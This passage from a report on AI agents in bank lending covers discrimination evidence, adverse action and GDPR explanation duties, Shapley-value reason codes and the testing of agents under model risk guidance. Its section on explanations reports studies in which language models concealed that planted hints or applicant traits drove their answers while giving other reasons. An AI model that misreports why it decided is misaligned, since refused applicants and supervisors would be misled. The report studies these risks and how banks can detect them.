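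Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, stop using the variable and the immigration rule, and report regularly on its compliance. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

Complaints alone don't prove discrimination, as the Apple Card case shows. In 2019, people alleged that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, was giving women lower credit limits than men or unfairly rejecting them. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination, intended or not, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* reports that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable results.

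Much of the suspicion seems to have come from couples who compared their credit limits. The head of the regulator, quoted by Banking Dive, pointed out that someone who is only an authorised user on a spouse's accounts may wrongly assume that the couple have the same credit profile. The regulator's comparison was a sensible test of whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, but it couldn't show whether the credit characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage, for instance because the family's loans were in the husband's name.

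### Experiments with language models

Researchers can test a language model more directly by giving it the same application twice and changing only the applicant's race. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They made 6,000 versions of 1,000 real mortgage applications by giving each one every combination of three credit scores and two races, Black and white. They then asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

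The models recommended denying Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates. At a low credit score of 640, the main model approved about 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of otherwise identical Black applicants. Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Adding an instruction to avoid bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates by about 60%.

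In an earlier experiment at the AI company Anthropic, by contrast, the Claude 2 model tended to favour women and non-white people, and to disadvantage people over 60, when given no special instructions. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave the model 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, including loan approvals, and varied the person's age, gender and race.

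Banks can now use much newer models, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date. Both experiments also tested single answers, whereas an agent might gather more evidence before it decides. Lenders don't normally tell a model an applicant's race, although it could guess from a name, an address or a college. Still, the bias varied with the model and with a sentence of instructions, so a bank that tests its loan agent once and then changes the model or the instructions no longer knows whether the agent is fair.

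### US law on unintended discrimination

Whether an American bank has to look for such patterns increasingly depends on where it lends. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For decades, regulators read it as also covering *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking rule harms one group more without a good enough business reason. Earnest's use of college default rates is a typical example.

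The federal government has largely abandoned that reading. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate impact the lowest priority, and the OCC stopped examining banks for it that July. In April 2026, the CFPB finalised a rule under which the Act doesn't cover disparate impact. It is still illegal to discriminate intentionally or to use a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for race.

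For mortgages, the Supreme Court's 2015 holding that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact still stands, and an agency can't overturn it by changing its own rules. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with Earnest. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, a note by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, describes the settlement as part of a run of state enforcement while federal enforcement shrank.

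Discrimination by AI agents is hard to classify as intended or unintended. If an agent guesses an applicant's race from their name and marks them down for it, it is treating that person differently because of race, although nobody at the bank meant it to. A lawyer could argue that this is illegal even under the narrower federal reading, but the bank could reply that there was no intent, and courts have yet to settle the question. A bank whose agent marked down applicants from particular colleges would be much safer from federal action, even if the effect on Black applicants were the same.

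### The banks' reply that people are no better

Banks can fairly respond that people also make wrong and discriminatory decisions. Wells Fargo's employees reviewed the accounts its system flagged, and more than a million customers still lost access to their money. The attorney general objected to Earnest's models and to the arbitrary staff decisions on which the company had trained them.

Dobbie, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a British high-cost lender that assigned applicants to loan officers more or less at random. The researchers compared profits on borderline loans to different groups and found that the officers were biased against immigrants and older people, in the sense that the lender would have made more money in the long run by approving more of them. The researchers traced this bias to the officers' incentives, which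 rewarded short-term results.

Automation can reduce such gaps. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines US government-backed pandemic loans to small businesses, on which lenders carried no credit risk. Traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their processing. This was partly because automation made small loans cheaper to process, so the improvement didn't come only from removing prejudice.

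The evidence on mortgage pricing is more mixed. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace, 2022) estimates that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States pay over $450 million a year more in interest than equally risky white borrowers. Online lenders had smaller gaps than other lenders on some government-insured mortgages, but similar ones on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big mortgage finance companies.

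These studies mostly concern conventional software, so they don't establish that an AI agent would be fairer than an underwriter. They do show that a supervisor should compare an agent with the people it replaces rather than with a perfect lender. The comparison has to include how many applicants each mistake affects, because a biased agent handles all of the bank's applicants instead of the share a single prejudiced underwriter would see.

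A bank can find bias much more easily in an agent than in a human underwriter. It can run one application through the agent 500 times, changing only the name, and count the refusals for each name. This test wouldn't work on an underwriter, who would soon recognise the application.

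## Whether a bank can give the true reason for a decision

Running one application through a loan agent 500 times can show how often a name changes the result, but not why the agent refused a particular applicant. The bank owes explanations to the customer, the validator and the supervisor, who each need something different.

The customer needs a reason they can check against their circumstances. The validator, who independently checks the agent, needs to know how it behaves across all applicants, such as whether it marks down people with irregular incomes more than their default rate justifies. The supervisor needs to know whether the bank understands its system and whether the reasons in its letters to customers match its records.

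*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, calls an explanation of one output "local" and an explanation of the model's overall behaviour "global". It also cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. A complete account of a model built from hundreds of decision trees would be accurate but no use to an applicant. Any letter the bank sends therefore gives only part of that account, and the law limits what the bank can leave out.

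### What American lenders have to state

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the adverse action notice. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just cite its internal policy or write that the applicant's score was too low.

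In the United States, the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons in a lender's notice to describe accurately the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because it looks odd. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

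The commentary was clearly written for scorecards and human underwriters. The reasons for a refusal must come from the factors the scorecard scored or, if a person made the decision, from what that person reviewed. An agent that reads documents and weighs them fits neither description well. The sensible reading is that the bank must report what the agent relied on, which assumes the bank can find out.

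The CFPB warned lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a box on the CFPB's sample form was enough only if the box gave the real principal reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

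The duty to give specific reasons remains, because withdrawing an interpretation doesn't change the regulation. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a note by the law firm Venable, lists three key changes in the April 2026 rule, none of which concerns notices. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03" that repeats the old warning, but may have meant the withdrawn 2022 circular. A bank would be unwise to rely on either circular when the regulation is clear enough.

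Enforcement is less certain. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained in November that the OCC's framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework does count explainability as a risk factor, but it sets no standards for banks, so it can't determine how clear a reason has to be.

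Agents also complicate a lender's separate duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to disclose when its decision relied on information from outside the applicant and its own files. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that an applicant refused over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. An underwriter would know whether the record came from the applicant or a screening company. If an agent can get the record either way, the bank has to log the source of every fact to send the right notice.

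Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027, when banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. A list of data helps customers catch errors, but it doesn't explain the decision. If an agent read a year of a customer's bank transactions, the customer might receive 900 lines with no indication of which ones affected the outcome.

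### What European customers can ask for

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

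In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the claimant, CK, had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An expert in Vienna had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a year of other people's scores for comparison. The court said that neither a formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, but that complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining. It suggested that the Viennese court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

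An agent's log of the 60 searches and calculations behind a refusal may be excellent evidence for a validator, but the bank can't send it to the applicant as an explanation.

The CJEU also ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer should see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A bank whose supplier won't reveal how its agent works could therefore be unable to comply. This position is common. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which half the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

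German authorities have fined two financial companies for unexplained refusals. One was Deutsche Kreditbank, which Berlin's data protection authority fined €300,000 in May 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The bank had automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit history and a high income, then failed to explain why in terms the customer could understand.

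Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined an unnamed financial company €492,000 in 2025. According to the authority's own *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company had refused cards to several customers with good credit, and when they asked for reasons, its answers fell short of what the law required. The fine would have been higher if the company hadn't cooperated and worked to improve its process. The company accepted the fine.

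Both fines were for poor explanations, and neither authority had to show that the refusals were wrong. That makes such cases much easier to bring than cases about unfair lending. The fines are small for a large bank, but a bank that can't explain one refusal probably can't explain thousands of similar ones.

### A refusal worked through

With a scorecard, the bank can find the reasons for a decision by arithmetic. Suppose the average applicant scores 620 and the cut-off is 600. One applicant scores 40 points below average on card utilisation (the share of her credit card limit she is using), 25 below on income and 15 below on length of credit history. Her total is 540, so the bank refuses her.

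The bank writes the notice using *reason codes*, standard phrases that each stand for one factor. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender can choose them in several ways, such as comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose the people who only just pass score 600, losing 5 points on utilisation, 15 on income and none on history.

| Factor | Points below the average applicant | Points below those who just passed |
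|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 40 | 35 |
| Income | 25 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 60 |

Utilisation ranks first under both methods, but income and credit history swap places. A bank that gave only two reasons could cite her income under one accepted method and her credit history under the other, so in this case it would do better to list all three.

Even then, she can't tell from the list what to do. She might pay down her card, gain 40 points, apply again and be refused with a score of 580. A *counterfactual* explanation, which gives a change that would have altered the result, would help more. Suppose the scorecard takes off one point for every percentage point of utilisation above 30%, and 2.5 points for every $1,000 of income below $50,000. She uses 70% of her limit and earns $40,000. The bank could tell her that it would have approved the loan if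 she had used 30% of her limit and earned $48,000.

That is true, but so are other counterfactuals. If she waits until her credit history is long enough to recover those 15 points, she needs to earn only $42,000. A bank that picks the smallest change in points may recommend something she can't do, when waiting longer might be easy. Regulation B doesn't require a counterfactual. European law doesn't strictly require one either, although the CJEU's suggestion makes it an attractive way to comply.

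### When the factors interact

A scorecard adds up the points for each factor, but in a machine-learning model the effect of one factor can depend on another. High credit utilisation might matter little for an applicant with a good income and a great deal for one without. If the bank refuses the second applicant, it has to decide how much of the refusal to attribute to utilisation and how much to income.

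Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer one answer. Start with an average applicant and change the factors to the real applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score moves at each step. The result depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here φᵢ is factor i's share of the result, n is the number of factors, the sum covers all n! orders, P is the set of factors changed before i in a given order, and v is the model's score.

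Suppose that in the new model high utilisation alone takes 20 points off the applicant's score, low income alone takes off 5, and the two together take off 65. Her short history still takes off 15 regardless of the other factors, so she scores 540 again.

| Order of changes | Points lost to utilisation | Points lost to income |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, then income | 20 | 45 |
| Income, then utilisation | 60 | 5 |
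| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 25 |

These are the same numbers as on the scorecard, so the bank would send the same notice with the same reasons in the same order. But if she pays down her card this time, only the 5 points for income and the 15 for history remain, and she passes with exactly 600, whereas the same step left her at 580 under the scorecard. Shapley values divide up a result fairly, but a customer can't learn from them what would change it. A bank that turns them into advice can mislead people even if it calculated every value correctly.

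A model with 20 factors has more than a million possible combinations of them, so SHAP, the usual software for this calculation, often relies on estimates or shortcuts. Some combinations describe no real person, such as a 22-year-old with a 15-year credit history, and the model's score for such a person means little. The result also depends on the choice of baseline, as it did with the reason codes.

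Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that with methods like SHAP, small changes in the data can produce very different explanations, and that a plausible explanation can still be misleading. There is also no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They suggest requiring several methods instead of one, which would at least let a validator see where the results differ.

An accurate explanation of a score can also fail to show whether the score was right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, relays an argument by three researchers in Germany that people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision was wrong. That seems right, because SHAP can correctly show that low income lowered the applicant's score by 25 points even when the bank's record of her income is wrong.

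### Reasons a bank has to keep secret

A counterfactual explanation tells a customer what would have changed the bank's decision. It helps an honest borrower, because someone who pays down her card is less likely to default, but in fraud detection it helps the criminal. If a bank explains that it stopped a $900 transfer because it checks payments over $850 to new recipients, the next thief will keep the transfer below $850.

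Banks can often avoid revealing a rule by describing its result instead. A message such as "We stopped this payment because it looked unusual. Was it you?" reveals almost nothing about the rule, and an honest customer can fix the problem in seconds.

Decisions based on suspected money laundering are harder to explain, because the law may forbid the bank to give its reason. If a US bank files a suspicious activity report, it can't tell the customer or otherwise reveal that the report exists, although the underlying transactions themselves aren't secret. In Britain, tipping off a customer about a report can lead to two years in prison. British banks must normally give a specific explanation when they close accounts opened since late April 2026, but not if doing so would be unlawful.

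Regulation B still applies when a bank suspects a loan applicant. If the agent couldn't confirm that a payslip was real, the bank can truthfully write "unable to verify income", one of the standard reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. If the only reason was a money-laundering alert, there may be no honest wording that is both specific and safe to disclose. The bank can't lawfully make up a different reason, so it needs legal advice, and an agent shouldn't write the letter.

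An agent that answers customers shouldn't have access to the investigation file, because it might reveal the file to a customer who asks persistently enough. If the bank refuses to discuss a freeze only when it has filed a report, customers can also infer from a refusal that it has filed one. The bank therefore has to use the same vague wording for some innocent customers, including those flagged by mistake.

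The bank can still record the real reason and show it to its supervisor. GDPR lets governments pass laws restricting people's access to information, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The CJEU's solution for trade secrets, in which an authority sees what the customer can't, would also suit many account freezes. Someone could then check the reason on behalf of a customer whose account was wrongly frozen.

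### Why an agent's own explanation may be wrong

If a bank asked its agent why it refused a loan, the agent would give a fluent explanation that might not be the real reason. For example, it might cite a low income and a large card balance, which could both be true of the applicant without having caused the refusal.

A language model writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, by producing likely text one piece at a time. Nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches the computation that led to the decision. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that even this reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

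Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the actual cause. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for answers that the hint had evidently produced.

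The problem looks much smaller when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and argued for each answer. They found this inconsistency in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

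The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible. The hints were irrelevant material that pushed the model towards an answer, while the paired questions contained very little to distract it. A loan file is more like the experiment with hints, because it contains many details that shouldn't affect the decision, including the applicant's name, address and writing style.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. It tested models on hiring, university admissions and loan approvals, using software that changes one feature of an application at a time and looks for features that shift a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. Across these tasks, the software found hidden influences that a bank relying on the model's stated reasons would have missed, including gender, race, English proficiency and how formally the applicant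 wrote.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported a more hopeful result in 2025. It found that when a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the written steps were usually informative. In lending, that would apply to a long calculation of whether an applicant can afford the repayments. It offers little reassurance about prejudice, because a model can mark someone down for their name without writing out any steps.

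Companies have since replaced the models in the 2025 experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But a bank using a newer model would still need its own evidence that that model's explanations are faithful before it put them in adverse action notices. A bank violates Regulation B if it gives a plausible reason that wasn't the actual one, even if the refusal was correct.

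### Deciding with a simpler model, keeping evidence, or testing instead

The surest remedy is to have a scorecard or another interpretable model (one whose workings a person can follow) make the decision instead of the agent. The bank could then calculate the reasons exactly, as in the example above. The agent could still collect the documents, read the payslips and fill in the applicant's income.

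This moves the risk to the inputs. If the agent reads a monthly income of $3,400 as $2,400, the notice will correctly give income as a principal reason, but the customer will still have been wronged. That error is easy to find if the bank tells the customer what income it used. It is much harder to detect that the tone of a customer's letter influenced the agent's decision.

With a scorecard, the bank also loses some of the benefits it bought the agent for. A scorecard can't take into account that a self-employed applicant has just signed a large contract, for example. The bank could refer such cases to an underwriter, at a cost. A scorecard may also be less accurate, depending on the loans, and the bank can measure the difference. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest requiring developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one. For ordinary consumer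 loans, where the law requires specific reasons for every refusal, a small gain in accuracy probably doesn't justify an unreliable explanation.

If a bank lets the agent decide, it needs a full log of each case, including the exact version of the model and its instructions. The log shows what information the agent had, but not how much weight the agent gave to each piece.

The bank can get closer to the cause by running the case again with a piece of information removed. Suppose an agent refuses an applicant in 19 out of 20 runs, but in only 4 out of 20 without the landlord's letter. The letter evidently mattered, whatever reason the agent gave. The bank needs repeated runs because the agent's answers can vary. It also needs the version of the model that made the decision, which a third-party supplier may have retired.

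Such experiments cost more than reading reasons off a scorecard, and they can miss causes that nobody thought to remove. If two documents point to the same problem, removing only one may not change the decision. The experiments would suit disputed refusals and regular samples better than every letter the bank sends.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are also open to accepting testing in place of part of the explanation. A supervisor could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of its explainability standards if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its results, add human oversight and be ready to shut it down quickly. They would allow this only for small gaps in explainability and would take account of how risky the use is.

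Supervisors disagree on how well a bank must understand a third-party model. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates doesn't let a bank treat such a model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate the model with the best information it can get. If examiners applied the Emirati rule literally, it would exclude most language models, since even their developers can't fully explain them.

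Testing makes most sense for fraud detection, where the customer mainly needs the bank to be right and to fix its mistakes quickly. It can't replace an explanation in lending. A prudential supervisor could relax its own standards for an agent that predicts defaults unusually well, but the bank would still have to give each refused applicant the actual reason, because Regulation B has no exception for accurate models and the CJEU allows none for complex models.

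## Whether an AI agent can be tested as banks test models

A supervisor can accept tests in place of part of an explanation only if the tests show how the agent will behave. Banks have an established way of testing models, which US supervisors set out in detail in 2011. The supervisors replaced that guidance in April 2026 and left AI agents out of the new version.

### How banks test a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. Under the guidance, banks should develop models soundly, have them validated independently, and monitor them for as long as they are in use. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", or criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed.

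For a credit scorecard, the developers would document its purpose and data, and test it on unusual applicants as well as typical ones. Validators with no stake in the result would then check whether the design makes sense, and alter the inputs slightly to see whether the score changes sharply. If they found serious faults, the bank should reject the scorecard or use it only within tight limits. Once the scorecard was in use, the bank would review it at least once a year and validate any material change.

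Validators also back-test models by comparing their forecasts with results. Suppose a scorecard predicts that 160 of 5,000 borrowers (3.2%) will default. Chance alone would rarely push the number above about 185, so 240 defaults would be strong evidence that the scorecard no longer works. An agent that only approves or refuses loans produces no forecast to compare with the defaults.

Other parts of SR 11-7 suit agents better. SR 11-7 tells banks to study overrides, cases where staff reject a model's output. If the overrides consistently improve results, the model probably needs rebuilding. A bank could apply the same check to an agent if an underwriter reviews its refusals.

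### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance, SR 26-2. The guidance replaces SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, according to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

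According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people considered the 2011 guidance too prescriptive, yet unclear in key areas. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* drops the annual review and lets the timing depend on the model. It places more weight on the rigour of validation than on the validators' position in the organisation. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

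The agencies also narrowed their 2011 definition of model risk, which covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. It now covers only adverse financial consequences, so a model that wrongly refuses thousands of good applicants could count as low risk if the bank loses little money.

The new definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so Bank of America's three-indicator fraud filter would probably fall outside it. The old definition in SR 11-7 may not have covered the filter either, but that guidance also called for rigorous controls over more qualitative methods that weren't models.

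A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, so the exclusion doesn't permit banks to leave agents untested. Other machine-learning models remain in scope. If an agent reads a payslip and passes the income to a scorecard, the bank has guidance on validating the scorecard but not the agent, even though a misread payslip would distort the score.

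The agencies promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future." The consultancy CRA still called it "planned" on July 9, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). It doesn't seem to have appeared by early December, so there are no formal responses showing what banks want from guidance on agents.

### Britain kept AI under the same principles

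By contrast, the British PRA's Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), in effect since May 2024, sets expectations for all types of model, including those that use AI.

| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a model | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates from "complex" methods | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |
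| Review of models in use | At least yearly | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's risk tier |
| Banks mainly concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Those above $30 billion in assets | Those allowed to use their own models to calculate capital |

The last row matters for AI-native banks because a new bank could make nearly every decision with AI and still fall outside the formal scope of SS1/23. New banks are usually small and calculate their capital with the standard formulas. In the United States, a new bank would probably also be below the $30 billion threshold, although the agencies say the guidance may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

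The PRA met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss AI under SS1/23, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The slides for those meetings, the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), warn that checking a model every six months may not be enough if the model keeps adjusting itself. They also note that firms often test a model on clean data and then use it in much messier conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic.

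The slides describe firms whose policies rated every AI model as at least medium complexity but whose inventories listed some as low. They also recommend that firms add up small changes. If ten updates each alter 0.3% of decisions, none may look important enough to trigger a new validation, but together they could alter 3%.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers three meetings in late 2025, reports that several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But several said their traditional approach to validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents spread, because they could no longer expect to understand how a system's inputs led to its outputs. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The participants' firms have a reason to oppose stricter validation, since they would have to pay for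 it, but their technical point is sound.

### What is different about an agent

A scorecard gives the same applicant the same score every time, so each case needs to be tested only once, but an agent may decide the same case differently from one run to the next. If it wrongly refuses a particular applicant in one run out of 20, a tester who runs the case once has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and one who runs it 20 times still has a 36% chance of missing it.

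The range of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle. A scorecard with ten questions and six possible answers to each has about 60 million combinations, but a validator needs to check only the 60 entries in the points table, because the points add up. An agent reads letters, photographs of payslips and a year of transactions. Nobody can list everything it might receive, and a validator who has seen its response to one letter can infer little for certain about its response to the next.

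Suppliers also change the software after the bank has tested it. Members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts convened by the Bank of England and the FCA, discussed this in June and wanted firms to test both the whole system and its parts, since a supplier can update one part without the others (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The bank can test an update only if it knows about it. A contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates, or lets the bank stay on an older version while it tests the new one, may help more than another month of validation.

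An agent with tools can also do harm while reaching a correct decision. It might rightly refuse a loan but open another customer's file in the process, and a test that compared only the final answers would miss this. The tester therefore has to check the agent's actions too, in a realistic copy of the bank's systems, because tests on the live systems could freeze real accounts.

Errors accumulate over a long task. If each of ten steps works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten succeed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

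| Reliability of each step | All 10 steps succeed | All 20 succeed | All 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

If an agent handles 4,000 loan applications a month in ten steps each, the top left figure means it would make at least one error on about 380 of them. Some of those applications would still get the right decision, since a later step may correct the error or the error may not matter. But one misread payslip can make every later step wrong.

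American Banker's critique of SR 26-2 points to the same danger when several agents work together, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input. A bank can add a second agent to check the first one's work. If the first agent is wrong in 1% of cases and the checker catches 90% of those errors, errors remain in 0.1% of cases. But if both agents run on the same language model and miss the same things, the checker could approve most of the errors.

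### How many tests are enough

Suppose the bank runs *n* independent tests and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the bank needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

This is the statisticians' "rule of three". After *n* clean tests, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

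| Error rate the bank wants to rule out | Clean tests needed | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

The right target for an agent's error rate depends on how many decisions it makes and how much harm each error does. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent that handles 4,000 applications a month would make about four errors a month, which a bank might accept if it finds and corrects them. The same rate on card payments at a large bank would stop thousands of legitimate purchases a day.

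Thirty thousand tests is a lot of work because somebody has to establish the right answer to each one. At ten minutes a case, underwriters would need 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's time. The bank should repeat the tests after any material change, such as a new language model. Later rounds take much less work because the bank can reuse the answers. But developers may gradually tune the agent to cases they have seen before, so the bank also needs a supply of new ones.

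A good agent can also fail by bad luck. An agent that errs on average once in 100,000 cases has a tenth of the error rate allowed by the 1-in-10,000 standard, but a bank that required 30,000 tests without an error would have about a 26% chance of rejecting it. It would be better for the bank to decide beforehand how many extra tests to run after a failure, as in the table's last column, and to investigate the cause of each failure.

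The arithmetic holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. If a tester makes 30,000 cases by changing the names and amounts in 300 files, the bank learns much less than it would from 30,000 independent cases. The sample may also include too few people from small groups. If seasonal workers make up 1% of applicants, a representative sample of 30,000 contains only 300 of them. If the agent made no errors on that sample, the bank could rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 for applicants as a whole but only above 1 in 100 for seasonal workers. The bank would need to test many more seasonal workers to rule out the same error rate for them.

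### How agents have done in published tests

Results from public tests of customer service agents vary widely by task. In τ²-bench, which the AI company Sierra published in June 2025, an agent helps a simulated customer fix a phone problem while following the phone company's policy. At first, no model completed more than 49% of the phone tasks. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 completed 97%.

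Banking was harder. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), Shi, Zytek and colleagues had agents answer simulated bank customers and update their accounts, using about 700 linked documents on products and procedures. In early 2026, even the best models completed only about 25% of the tasks on a single attempt, and did much worse when they had to succeed every time. The agents struggled to find the right documents and apply complicated policies. The 25% figure is probably out of date, because newer models have come out since and the phone scores rose quickly.

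A higher average score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on general-assistant and customer-service tasks and measured qualities such as whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task. The newer models were much more capable but only slightly more reliable.

None of these tests is enough to approve an agent for refusing loans. τ²-bench has about a hundred phone-support tasks, so by the rule of three even a perfect score would show only that the error rate was probably below 3%. A high score advertised by a supplier is a reason for a bank to try the agent, but the bank still has to test the agent on its own policies, documents and customers.

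### What banks can do instead

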